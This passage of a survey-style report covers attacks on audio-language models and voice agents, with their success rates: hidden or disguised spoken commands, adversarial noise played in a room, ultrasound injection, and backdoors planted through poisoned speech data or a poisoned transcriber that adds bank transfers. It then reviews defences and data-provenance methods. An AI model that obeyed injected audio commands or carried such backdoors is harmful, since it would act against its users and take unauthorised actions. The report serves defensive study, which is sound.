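The first two services were closely related to public models. For Voxtral Small, the researchers used recordings prepared on the public Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different and much smaller language model. The success rate fell to between 14% and 65%. It fell most for the phishing link, perhaps because a link with one wrong character is useless, while a refusal can be worded in many ways.

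These rates somewhat overstate how well the attack would work in practice. For each misbehaviour, the researchers chose 50 trials that had already succeeded on the public model, so a new recording would succeed slightly less often. They also sent the audio as files through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs) and defined the tools themselves, whereas a finished product might convert the file, limit the tools or ask for confirmation. Still, 41% is a serious rate of unauthorised tool calls for a model whose language component the attacker had never seen.

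### Attacking only the encoder

The Voxtral Small result suggests that a shared encoder is a weak point. Many developers build on a public encoder such as OpenAI's Whisper and keep the rest of their systems secret. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, looked for an attack that needs access only to the encoder.

The researchers recorded a synthetic voice speaking a command and noted the encoder's output. They then computed a quiet sound that, when added to almost any speech, makes the encoder's output resemble its output for the command. Unlike AudioHijack, this attack makes the model process the recording as if it contained the spoken command. The attacker computes the sound once and can reuse it on recordings of different speakers.

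On Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, the average success rate across three collections of speech was 72.8% for a wake phrase, 92.6% for a command to unlock a door and 91.5% for a threat to delete data. The wake phrase's rate was lowest, at 61.0%, on one-second recordings of single words. Random noise with the same maximum amplitude never worked.

Ziv and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model transcribed the command exactly, and none of their tests showed a model unlocking anything. They also tested only one model, so their argument that one sound could work against many products with the same encoder is plausible but untested. The evidence from Voxtral Small only partly supports this argument, because AudioHijack used a complete related model, including its language half, to prepare those recordings.

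### Noise played in a room

Ziv and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, gave the model a digital file. Sadasivan and colleagues tested whether an attack could also work when played aloud. They computed a few seconds of noise to make Qwen2-Audio produce a wake phrase or a command, such as one to delete calendar events. The noise worked every time when they gave it to the model as a file. They then played it from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model.

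The unprepared noise never worked under these conditions. The researchers recomputed it while randomly shifting it in time, adding other noise and removing bands of frequencies, so that only a sound robust to such changes would score well. With all three changes, the model produced the intended text in all ten outputs. Removing frequency bands mattered most, since no version worked without it. The attack on the wake phrase still worked after the researchers told the model to ignore background noise.

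This result is weaker than "100%" suggests. The researchers scored ten outputs sampled from the model, which don't show how often a new playback in another room would work. Nobody was speaking to the model at the time. It also had no tools, so it could write out a command to delete calendar events but couldn't carry it out.

In another experiment, the noise was meant only to make the model misunderstand a user's speech. On 2,000 digital clips, the word error rate, measured against the model's transcripts of the clean speech, averaged 0.55 with the computed noise and 0.21 with random noise of similar strength. The difference persisted when the researchers played both kinds of noise aloud alongside 25 speech recordings. This attack is less alarming than a hidden command, but it has fewer ways to fail because any wrong transcript counts as success.

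### Talking over the user

Developers of the leading closed models don't publish the parameters, so an attacker can't run these calculations on those models directly. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used methods that need no calculations on the target model. They overlaid a second, disguised voice on the user's request and checked which of the two instructions the model followed. The disguises included ultrasound, distortion, whispering, very fast speech, dialects and foreign languages.

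The foreign-language version would have been useless against an assistant set to recognise only English. A modern model understands many languages, so an audible command can be hidden from the person holding the phone if they don't speak the language.

They tested 11 models with 200 pairs of instructions and simulated tools. The table gives averages over ten disguises for five of the models.

| Model | Followed the attacker | Completed the user's request: no attack → attack |
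|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 69.1% | 93.0% → 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 82.0% → 36.8% |
| GPT-4o audio preview | 49.6% | 83.0% → 29.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 45.1% | 93.5% → 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.0% | 42.0% → 10.1% |

For Gemini 3 Pro under attack, the rates of following the user's request and following the hidden command add up to 110%, so the model must have done both in at least a tenth of trials. This is the worst case for the user, who gets the expected result and has little reason to suspect that the model did anything else.

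Liu and colleagues suggest that better hearing makes models more vulnerable. Much of the pattern may instead arise because weak models fail at the attacker's task as they do at everything else. Flash-Lite completed only 42% of ordinary requests. Dividing each model's attack rate by its success rate on ordinary requests gives 64% for Flash-Lite and 74% for Gemini 3 Pro, a much smaller gap than the raw attack rates show. Qwen3-Omni-Flash scores only 48% on this measure, although it was as good as Gemini 3 Pro at ordinary requests, so a capable model is evidently not always an easy target.

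Success rates varied widely with how the command was disguised. On Gemini 3 Pro, commands in a foreign language succeeded 90.5% of the time and whispered commands 16%. Simulated ultrasound succeeded 92% of the time, but the researchers mixed these files digitally, so they didn't test whether a real microphone would have turned the ultrasound into speech. Another language model helped judge the outcomes and may have misjudged some. Google and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests.

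Some physical tests support the digital ones. From half a metre away, attacks succeeded 69% of the time on average with the attacker's speaker directly in front of the device, and 28% with it at a right angle. The researchers also attacked a phone with the Doubao AI assistant while 20 volunteers, who didn't know when an attack would come, used it to check the weather and plan a route. Ultrasonic commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. In one office test, the assistant turned on location sharing and texted the link to the attacker's phone. The volunteers came from the researchers' own laboratory and used only one type of phone, but this test showed that a hidden command could complete an action on a real device while someone was using it.

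### Sounds that trigger a backdoor

An attacker who can poison a speech model's training data can choose a sound and teach the model to respond to it, instead of having to compute one that exploits the finished model. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open audio-language models on examples of refusing harmful spoken requests, but poisoned 5% of those examples so that the models would comply when the sound had a certain property. The whole collection had 2,000 examples, so at most 100 were poisoned.

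| Trigger | Refused without the trigger | Complied with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Changed speaking speed | 100% | 100% |
| Emotional tone | 99.3% | 100% |
| Background noise | 99.3% | 88.7% |
| Accent | 98.9% | 51.1% |
| Volume | 89.6% | 4.9% |

Volume hardly worked, perhaps because recordings of the same speech vary so much in loudness that encoders learn to ignore it. Accent worked much better on one model (78.2%) than on the other two (34.3% and 40.7%).

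The accent backdoor was weaker than its success rate alone suggests. On a different set of harmful requests, the models complied 53.0% of the time with the accent and 45.3% of the time without it, so most of the apparent success came from a general weakening of their refusals.

A speed or emotion trigger needs no special equipment, and someone who talks fast or sounds upset might set it off by accident. In these tests, the trigger would make the model answer a harmful request, so a jailbreaker who knows about it is most likely to benefit. Lin and colleagues varied the poisoned share but not the size of the data set, so it is unclear whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters, as in the experiments on text.

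A particular person's voice can also serve as the trigger. Krčo and colleagues trained speech models to misbehave whenever one individual spoke, using two minutes of that person's real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program. The victim triggers the attack by talking, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's device or have to play any audio. With the actor Judi Dench as the target, a version of Whisper replaced the speaker's words with a fixed phrase in 90.2% of new recordings of her and in 1.7% of other people's recordings. With four other actors as targets, the success rate ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%.

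This attacker controls the fine-tuning as well as the data, and first trains the model to tell speakers apart. For the fixed phrase, skipping that stage and training only on the relabelled recordings worked about as often, but damaged ordinary transcription more. Poisoned data might therefore be enough for the simplest version of the attack, if the attacker could poison as large a share of the training data as the researchers did.

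In a harder test, the poisoned Whisper transcribed whatever the target said and added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer in 93.2% of her recordings. The researchers passed the altered transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank, which made the transfer in 47.9% to 82.3% of cases, depending on the agent. Multiplying the two rates suggests that roughly 45–77% of her recordings would lead to a transfer.

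The agents in this test received a false transcript as their user's own message, so they had not confused data with instructions. Training an agent to resist prompt injection would not help much here, because the request appears to come from the user it is supposed to obey. An operator who compared the transcript with the recording would immediately see the difference, but people use transcription largely so that they don't have to listen to recordings.

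## Detecting and limiting hidden audio commands

An operator can try to stop a hidden command at the microphone, in the recorded signal, inside the model, in the model's response, or when the model tries to act. Defences at the microphone can keep a command from reaching the model, but they don't protect against an altered file that a user uploads. Limits on the model's actions apply however the command arrived, though they don't stop the model from giving a false answer.

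### Blocking sound at the microphone

A filter has to remove ultrasound before the microphone's circuits turn it into speech. *DolphinAttack* recommended microphones that suppress ultrasound, like the one in the iPhone 6 Plus. It also proposed a circuit that detects ultrasound carrying a speech signal and subtracts the resulting command. Ordinary speech would pass through unchanged because it is unrelated to the ultrasound.

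Both ideas require new hardware. *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) explains why owners can't easily add a filter to an existing device. The microphone usually sits in a closed chip, circuits vary between products, and an external electronic filter needs its own sensor and power supply. The paper instead proposes a small 3D-printed resin cover for the microphone. Cavities in the cover absorb sound between 16,000 and 40,000 hertz, and another part amplifies sound between 2,000 and 4,000 hertz to distort adversarial perturbations. The resin is opaque, so it also blocks lasers.

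In tests of the cover on nine phones and smart speakers, more than 93% of ultrasonic attacks from half a metre away failed, as did more than 97% of attacks using adversarial perturbations from 10 centimetres. The devices still recognised every ordinary command in the test, including those from 20 volunteers. But other researchers had designed the attacks without this cover in mind, and an attacker who knew its fixed frequency bands could try to work around them. The cover may also interfere with features that use ultrasound, such as gesture sensing. It doesn't stop electromagnetic attacks, and the tests didn't include ultrasound sent through a tabletop.

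### Finding traces of ultrasound in a recording

Manufacturers could instead add software that looks for signs of an attack. *EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that ultrasound fades faster than audible sound as it travels. A device with several microphones can compare the signal at each one and estimate how fast it is fading. *EarArray* reports 99% accuracy with two microphone arrays that the researchers built for the purpose.

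Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MicGuard*, looked for traces that need only one microphone. A device that takes 48,000 samples a second can't represent a tone of 32,000 hertz correctly. If some of that tone gets past the filter, it appears in the recording at the difference between the two numbers:

|32,000 − 48,000| = 16,000 hertz

A steady line at 16,000 hertz in a recording's spectrum may mean that someone sent a command on a 32,000-hertz carrier. Some lasers leave a similar line, but other lasers and electromagnetic attacks don't, so a second stage measures how disordered the spectrum is and compares it with that of ordinary audio.

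Papers often summarise such detectors by their AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked recording a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if two attacked clips score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the attacked clip scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

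*MicGuard* had an average AUC of 0.98 on 16 devices. *Learning Normality is Enough* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reached 0.995 on 24 devices with a detector trained only on normal audio. Its equal error rate was 2.23%, meaning that at one setting it missed 2.23% of attacks and flagged 2.23% of normal recordings. At that setting, a household that gives 50 commands a day would get about one false alarm daily. The manufacturer could choose a setting with fewer false alarms, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

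Differences between microphones can make detectors much less reliable. Ning, Wang and Tang recorded the same attack on several devices and tested an older detection method on the recordings. One of the method's three measurements varied by 81% between devices, and it classed the attack as legitimate on three phones. They were promoting a rival approach, and their result doesn't show that the two newer detectors would also fail, since those were designed to cope with this variation.

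A detector also has to work quickly. Liu and colleagues, who sent ultrasound through tabletops, warn that a command may already have run by the time the detector raises an alarm. Some systems respond by disabling the microphone, which limits the damage but also gives an attacker an easy way to switch off somebody's assistant.

### Checking that a live person is speaking

A liveness check tests whether speech came from a person or a loudspeaker. One clue is pop noise, the burst that breath makes when it hits a nearby microphone. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) describes detectors that use pop noise and others that use wireless signals or sonar.

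Detection accuracy depends heavily on the test. *Void*, a lightweight liveness detector, had an equal error rate of 0.3% on one collection of 255,173 voice samples and 11.6% on a smaller public collection. At 11.6%, an assistant would reject more than one in nine genuine commands.

Liveness checks can't protect a user who uploads a meeting recording or opens a voice message, because nobody expects that audio to be live. They also can't determine whether a speaker has permission to give a command, so a visitor talking to somebody else's smart speaker would pass. They don't detect a poisoned transcriber that adds a bank transfer to whatever a user says, because the user's speech is live.

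### Altering the sound and comparing the results

People can still understand speech after compression or a small change in speed, but an adversarial perturbation often depends on fine detail that these changes destroy. A defender can therefore alter every recording in this way before the model processes it, or run the model on both the original and the altered version and flag the recording if the outputs differ too much.

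Sadasivan and colleagues tried the first option against their wake-phrase noise, both as the original file and as recorded on a phone.

| Change to the sound | Attack success: original file | Attack success: phone recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Sample rate changed by 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
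| Neural compression, 12 kilobits per second or less | 0% | 0% |
| Neural compression, 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

The most effective defence tested was neural compression, in which a neural network encodes the sound compactly and rebuilds it. In these tests, the attackers had prepared noise for one phrase and hadn't planned for any of the changes made to the audio. Sadasivan and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about such a defence would get around it, as they had done with shifts in time. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of audio agents, also cites attacks that survive ordinary lossy compression.

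Chen and colleagues tried to detect AudioHijack by altering recordings in four ways, including resampling and filtering, and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The AUC was below 0.6 for all four, only slightly better than guessing. They think the distortions failed to remove AudioHijack's changes, which resemble a natural echo.

Hiding some of the audio tokens from the model worked better, with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.85. Hiding a smaller share gave better results than hiding a larger one. The equal error rate was still between 21% and 36%. At 21%, a setting that caught about four in five attacks would also flag about one in five clean recordings.

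### Warning the model and reading its attention

The easiest defence is to warn the model in its prompt. Chen and colleagues explained auditory prompt injection to Voxtral-Mini and gave it examples of a normal exchange and a hijacked one. The warning cut AudioHijack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, but by more for false refusals and phishing links. The recordings had been prepared for a model without the warning, so they were not designed to overcome it.

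AudioHijack changes the model's attention in a way that can be used to detect the attack. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the model's attention went to the recording and to the request as it produced each answer, and trained a simple classifier on the difference. The classifier had 98% precision and 93% recall, by far the best result among their countermeasures. Recall fell to 69% against an attacker who expected the detector.

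Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, also used a model's internal activity, but to prevent jailbreaks. They found that this activity often indicates that a spoken request is harmful even when the model fails to refuse it. Their system detects that signal and switches on extra components that make the model refuse. Across six models, the share of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4%, with few extra refusals of harmless requests. This may not carry over to hidden commands, because "email my calendar to this address" is a reasonable request when it comes from the user, and a detector of harmful content doesn't measure who gave the command.

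### Reviewing the answer, and the problem of rare attacks

Chen and colleagues also had the model review its own answer and report whether it matched the user's request. This caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of clean recordings. It did better when the answer was openly malicious, but caught hardly any attacks that made the model claim to hear nothing or refuse to help. Models sometimes give such answers for legitimate reasons, so the text alone is weak evidence of an attack.

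As with poisoned documents in a web corpus, false alarms would far outnumber real attacks. Suppose that 100 of a million clips contain attacks:

- Attacks caught: 100 × 0.28 = 28
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.04 ≈ 40,000

Only about one alarm in 1,400 would be real, and 72 attacks would get through. Most of the attention detector's alarms would also be false. If half of its test recordings were attacks, its 98% precision and 93% recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.9%. On the same million clips, it would catch 93 attacks and raise about 19,000 false alarms.

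Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Staff couldn't listen to 40,000 clips, but an assistant could ask an extra question after 4% of clips without annoying many people. The operator can also check a clip only if the model tries to do something risky after hearing it. If 10,000 clips meet that condition, including all 100 attacks, the same error rates give about 400 false alarms, and about one alarm in 15 is real.

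### Limiting what a recording can cause

*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which an interpretation of speech stops being provisional because the system has saved it, planned around it or turned it into a request for action. This boundary is a good place for a security check, since the system can still discard a mistaken interpretation. Saving something to memory should count as an action because it can affect later conversations.

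One rule is to treat recordings only as data, so a recording may affect what the model writes but not which tools it uses. Telling the model to follow this rule is unreliable, so software outside the model has to enforce it. Wang and colleagues describe systems for text agents that work out a plan from the user's request before the model reads any outside material, then block tool calls that don't fit the plan. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which a server issues a temporary certificate for the user's stated purpose, offers the agent only the tools it needs, and checks each action against the certificate.

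How much protection this gives depends on what the user asked for.

| User's request | Tools the task needs | What a hidden command could still do |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this meeting" | None | Corrupt the summary |
| "Email the minutes to everyone who attended" | Email, to those people only | Put false text or a bad link in the minutes |
| "Do whatever Anna asks in this voice message" | Unknown until the model processes the message | Almost anything the agent has permission to do |

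The rule fails for the third request, because the user wants the system to follow instructions in the recording. It is also hard to apply to a live microphone. A system can distinguish an uploaded file from a typed request, but a microphone in a room picks up the user, the television and an attacker in one signal. Wang and colleagues found that existing controls on tools rarely account for where a sound came from or who was speaking. The rule also fails if an attack changes the request itself, for example through a poisoned transcriber, because the plan would then include the attacker's addition.

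Permanent limits on an agent's permissions help in such cases because they don't depend on interpreting the request. For example, an agent that can't make payments can't be tricked into making a fraudulent one. *Aegis* (2026), a study of voice agents in customer service and similar roles, found that agents with direct access to raw records were vulnerable to authentication bypass and privacy leaks, while agents that could only submit predefined queries were much less vulnerable. For cars, *From Intent to Action* (2026) proposes running a command only if the tool is available, the request is clear, the speaker has authority and the vehicle's current state allows it.

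### Confirmation and hands-free use

An agent can also ask the user before it sends, downloads or pays for anything. AudioHijack's calendar-and-email attack succeeded 59% of the time on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked first, compared with 89–96% for attacks that needed only one web search or download.

The reduction is useful, but 59% is still high because the model under attack also controlled whether confirmation was requested. Ordinary software that holds every outgoing email until the user approves it would be harder to bypass. It should show the actual recipient and contents, since a hijacked model might describe the email falsely. The user should approve by something other than speech, such as a tap on the screen, because an attacker who can inject a spoken command may also be able to inject a spoken "yes".

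Requiring a tap on the screen to confirm a command defeats the purpose of a voice assistant for someone who is driving, cooking or unable to use their hands. Frequent requests for confirmation also teach people to agree without listening. A reasonable compromise is to let the assistant set timers, play music and answer questions without approval, but require it when an action is hard to undo or sends something to a new recipient. For people who can't touch a screen, the assistant could read the details aloud and ask them to repeat a randomly chosen word, which an attacker couldn't record in advance. This wouldn't stop an attacker who can hear the question and respond in time.

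It is hard to tell how far developers have adopted such measures. Xu and colleagues cite documents from Xiaomi and Alibaba's Qwen team that describe voice models with built-in tool use, but caution that the documents don't show that actions were carried out and verified. Chen and colleagues reported their attacks to Mistral AI and Microsoft, and their paper describes no resulting change to either company's products.

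Outside tests suggest that basic permission checks are still weak. *μ-Bench* (2026) tested current voice agents on tasks in conversations with several users. The software that runs the tools accepted the agent's account of who had made a request without checking the speaker's voice. Seeduplex 3.0 completed 50.0% of its tasks, but only 26.0% when the researchers counted any task with an unauthorised tool call as a failure. The other three agents with tools also scored at least 11 points lower under that rule, although nobody was attacking them.

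## Provenance of training data, sources and recordings

Provenance is a checkable record of where data came from and what people or programs did to it. Developers often have no reliable record of where their web pages, fine-tuning examples and recordings came from. A voice agent that accepts any claim about who is speaking likewise has no reliable record of where a command came from.

| What the record shows | Usual method | What it leaves open |
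|---|---|---|
| Who issued an item | Digital signature | Whether the issuer is honest or right |
| That nobody has changed it since | Hash | Whether it was false to begin with |
| What happened to it | Signed log of edits | Steps that nobody logged |
| That a model trained on it | Training record or proof | Whether it did any harm |

An item's provenance does not show that its content is true. *AI Data Security* (2025) also warns that signed records attached to media files help people judge whether a file is authentic, but not whether its content is true. The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued this guidance with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

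### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file. The common SHA-256 function turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Anyone who has the original hash can therefore check whether the file has changed by computing its hash again and comparing the two.

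Anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't identify the author. A digital signature can identify the author by using two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The author keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the file's hash. Other people can check the signature with the public key but can't produce a new one. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file. That person could have stolen the key, and the reader also needs a reliable way to find out whose public key it is.

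Suppose that on 1 March a data set lists the address of a web page about a medicine, with a hash of the page. A developer downloads the page on 1 June and keeps it only if its hash matches the listed one.

| Page on 1 March | Page on 1 June | Hash check | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Unchanged | Passes | A true page |
| True | Replaced with a falsehood | Fails | Nothing |
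| False | Unchanged | Passes | A false page |
| False | Corrected | Fails | Nothing |

Carlini and colleagues showed that someone who buys lapsed domains could change the listed pictures. Checking each download against the hash in the list stops this attack. The check does not detect a page that was already false when the maintainers listed it, and it rejects later changes even if they are honest corrections. An attacker who can edit the list could replace the hash along with the address, which the maintainers can prevent by signing the list.

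Hashes are less useful for a fresh crawl of the web because, according to the NSA guidance, there is no earlier, approved version of each page to compare with.

### Documentation and signed data sets

Most provenance records are ordinary documents, such as data-set descriptions, which explain who collected the data, how and under what licence, and model cards, which do something similar for models. Many are missing or wrong. In a 2023 audit of more than 1,800 text data sets, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, found that popular hosting sites omitted more than 70% of licences and had error rates above 50%. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of the hosting site Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card.

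A licence audit can reveal that a data set's stated origin is wrong, which is a good reason to examine the data more closely. But a licence only covers permission to use the data, and an attacker can publish poisoned data under a valid open licence.

The NSA guidance recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision. The records go into a log that allows new entries but no undetected changes to old ones. If the stored data fails its check before a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. The check would detect changes an intruder made after the maintainers signed the data set, but not poison an employee added before the signing. The log might help identify that employee later.

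Developers can sign finished models in the same way. The signature protects downloaders from tampered copies, but not from a backdoor the developer unknowingly trained into the model.

### Proving what a model was trained on

Documentation of training data depends on the developer's honesty. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers prove their claims about training data to an outside checker. The developer hands over the data in the order it was used, the code and the copies of the model saved during training. The checker reruns a few segments of the training and compares the results with the saved copies. The developer must also fix the random choices in advance, which makes it harder to invent a different data set that leads to the same model.

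Because rerunning is expensive, they added a cheaper test based on the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just seen. For a text *d*, they measured

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*

Suppose both losses are 3.0 before the model trains on *d*. Just afterwards, the loss on *d* is 2.6, so memorisation has risen from 0 to 0.4, and it then fades gradually. If memorisation doesn't rise like this for the texts in a declared segment, the developer probably didn't train on them. The procedure can add as little as 1.3% to the computation required for the run.

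Choi and colleagues' method is poorly suited to finding poison. They accept that any check that takes little compute will almost certainly miss a few changed items. Their memorisation test also checks for declared text that the developer left out of training, but a developer hiding poison would add undeclared text.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, designed a system to detect additions as well. At every update, it records a hash of the data and a fingerprint of the model's parameters before and after. It also reruns a random 1% of updates to see whether the declared data really produces the recorded change. If *k* updates used undeclared data and the system reruns each update with probability *p*, the chance that it reruns none of them is

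(1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1%, a developer who secretly spread 250 poisoned documents over 250 updates would have about an 8% chance of escaping detection. Putting them in ten updates would raise the chance to about 90%, but might weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that poisoned examples had less effect when a batch contained many of them. In experiments with evenly spread changes, Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection at the doses that earlier research found effective.

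The researchers tested the system on models with up to two billion parameters. At that size, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The fast version depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machine and signs the records. They assume that the developer can't forge or alter it, which is a much weaker basis for trust than a mathematical proof.

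A zero-knowledge proof avoids that assumption. It lets a developer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or the parameters, but it is slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needed just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the natural place to start, because efficient methods change only a small set of added parameters.

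Despite its name, the "proof of training" in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies that a hidden model reaches a claimed score on chosen test text, not which data it was trained on. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to a signed description of an approved data set, but does not prove each training step.

Even a perfect proof of what a model was trained on would not have stopped the outsider attacks described earlier. If a stranger posts a poisoned comment and a crawler collects it, the developer can truthfully declare the page and prove that the model trained on it. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) acknowledges that its hash-based method guarantees only that the supplied data were used. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) likewise does not cover attacks in which the developer forges the data set before committing to it.

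The proofs become more useful once someone has identified the poisoned text. With Liu and Sharma's records, a checker can then ask whether a model trained on that text, and an honest developer can show that it didn't. The check relies on hashes, so a reworded copy would presumably need a separate query.

### Source records in retrieval systems

A retrieval system can store the address, retrieval time and hash of every passage, along with the answers that used it. When somebody finds a false passage, the operator can find every user who may have received a wrong answer because of it. If a harmless article has replaced the false one by the time an investigator visits the address, the hash shows that the model read something else, but the investigator needs a saved copy to see what it read.

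A company can go further and index only documents that named employees have signed. If an outsider sent a poisoned email, this would keep it out of an index that would otherwise add it automatically. It wouldn't stop the insider whom Zou and colleagues assume in their attack, but the signature would show whose key the insider used. A search assistant can't apply this rule to the open web because few authors sign their pages.

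### Signed recordings and watermarks

Content credentials are signed provenance records for media files. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. For a recording, the credentials can include the device or program that made it, later edits and a hash of the sound. If someone alters the sound without updating the record, the hash no longer matches. However, anyone can delete the record, and ordinary file conversion often removes it, so its absence proves little.

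A watermark is a faint signal in the sound itself, so deleting the file's metadata doesn't remove it. In a simple design, the program that generates the speech adds a secret pattern *w*, a long series of +1s and −1s, at a low strength *a*. The detector multiplies the recording by the same pattern, sample by sample, and takes the average:

average of (*x* + *aw*) · *w* = average of *xw* + *a*

Here *x* is the original sound. It is unrelated to the pattern, so its products with the pattern mostly cancel out in the average. Suppose the sound has a typical amplitude of 0.1 and the watermark has a strength of 0.003, about 30 decibels lower. Ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second gives 160,000 products, and the random part of their average is typically about 0.00025. The watermark is 12 times that size. Newer systems use neural networks to add and detect the pattern.

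Compression, editing and playback through a loudspeaker can weaken an audio watermark. In *How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine watermarking schemes against 22 types of removal attack, and none withstood them all.

Even an unremovable watermark would not reveal a hidden command in a genuine recording. Chen and colleagues' AudioHijack attack can start with a real person's speech and alter it slightly. A watermark detector checks only for a known pattern added by a speech generator, so it correctly finds none, and the command still works. A watermark is not a sign of danger either, since plenty of synthetic speech is harmless narration.

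Content credentials would help more here. If the recorder signed a meeting recording before an outsider altered it, a transcription service could detect the change. But the service would have to reject or flag unsigned files, or the attacker could avoid detection by deleting the signature. It would also have to consider who signed the file, because an attacker can make a recording with a hidden command and sign it.

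### Where a valid record misleads

A state broadcaster can attach a valid signature to every article it publishes, including false ones. The signatures make the articles easy to attribute, so a developer who distrusts the broadcaster can exclude them and a reader can see who is responsible. But a system that treats a valid signature as a sign of accuracy would give the falsehoods extra weight.

An anonymous report of a safety defect may be true even though it has no provenance. The author may have left out identifying information for fear of losing a job. A pseudonym with its own cryptographic key is a partial solution, because it lets readers see that the same unknown person wrote several reports and judge the new one by whether the earlier ones were right.

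If a trusted site with open comments signs a whole page, its signature also covers comments written by strangers. The record then correctly identifies the page's publisher but gives the wrong impression of who wrote the comments. Separate records for the article and each comment would fix this, as long as the software that extracts the text keeps them apart.

Someone who takes over a lapsed domain gets its address and often its reputation. They can also get a valid certificate for encrypted connections, because the certificate only establishes control of the domain. The previous owner's signature would be harder to forge without the old private key. A developer could therefore review a site again when its signing key changes, though honest owners change keys too.

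Suppose an attacker has a signed recording of a homeowner asking an assistant to unlock the door, and plays it through a loudspeaker. The original file is authentic and unaltered, but the sound from the loudspeaker doesn't carry its signature. If the assistant's microphone signs the audio it records, that new signature is also valid, because the device did record those words at that time. Neither signature shows that the homeowner wants the door open now, so the assistant needs a fresh confirmation from the homeowner.

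### What governments ask for

The NSA guidance is not binding, but it is the most specific of the official texts on poisoning. To prevent the lapsed-domain attack, it recommends that maintainers publish hashes and that downloaders discard anything that doesn't match, which would have stopped the attack on the listed images. For Wikipedia snapshots, it recommends the random order or delay that Carlini and colleagues had suggested, but notes that both depend on editors who can recognise a false edit.

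Its advice on crawled pages is weaker. It suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many websites, but someone running a comment campaign could post the same claim on many of them. It advises organisations that can't check crawled data properly to avoid it, which is hard to reconcile with how developers train most large models. The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poison, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that this gave little protection against a simple backdoor. Its suggestion that abrupt changes in performance may indicate an attack would not help detect a backdoor that hasn't been triggered.

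The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties, although some don't apply yet. The Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament postponed the rules for high-risk systems in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Duty | Applies to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 10 and 15 | High-risk uses listed in the Act, including some biometric systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 15 | High-risk AI in products under EU product-safety law | 2 August 2028 |
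| Summary of training content | New general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Summary of training content | General-purpose models already on the market by August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of synthetic audio | New systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic audio | Systems on the market before then | 2 December 2026 |

High-risk systems already on the market when Articles 10 and 15 take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

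The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers of high-risk systems to manage how they collect data and where it comes from. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". A careful developer might find a poisoned data set while doing this work, but the article doesn't require hashes or signatures. The European Commission's *Article 15* explicitly requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes, which would include an adversarial recording. Whether it would have stopped a particular attack depends on the measures the developer chose. Neither article covers every chatbot. For general-purpose models, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points to Article 55.

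All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, even if the model is open source. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a provider must name its large public data sets and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, by amount of content. A smaller company can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains. The provider doesn't have to list individual pages or the exact mixture of sources, and it can leave out documents that the model only retrieves while in use.

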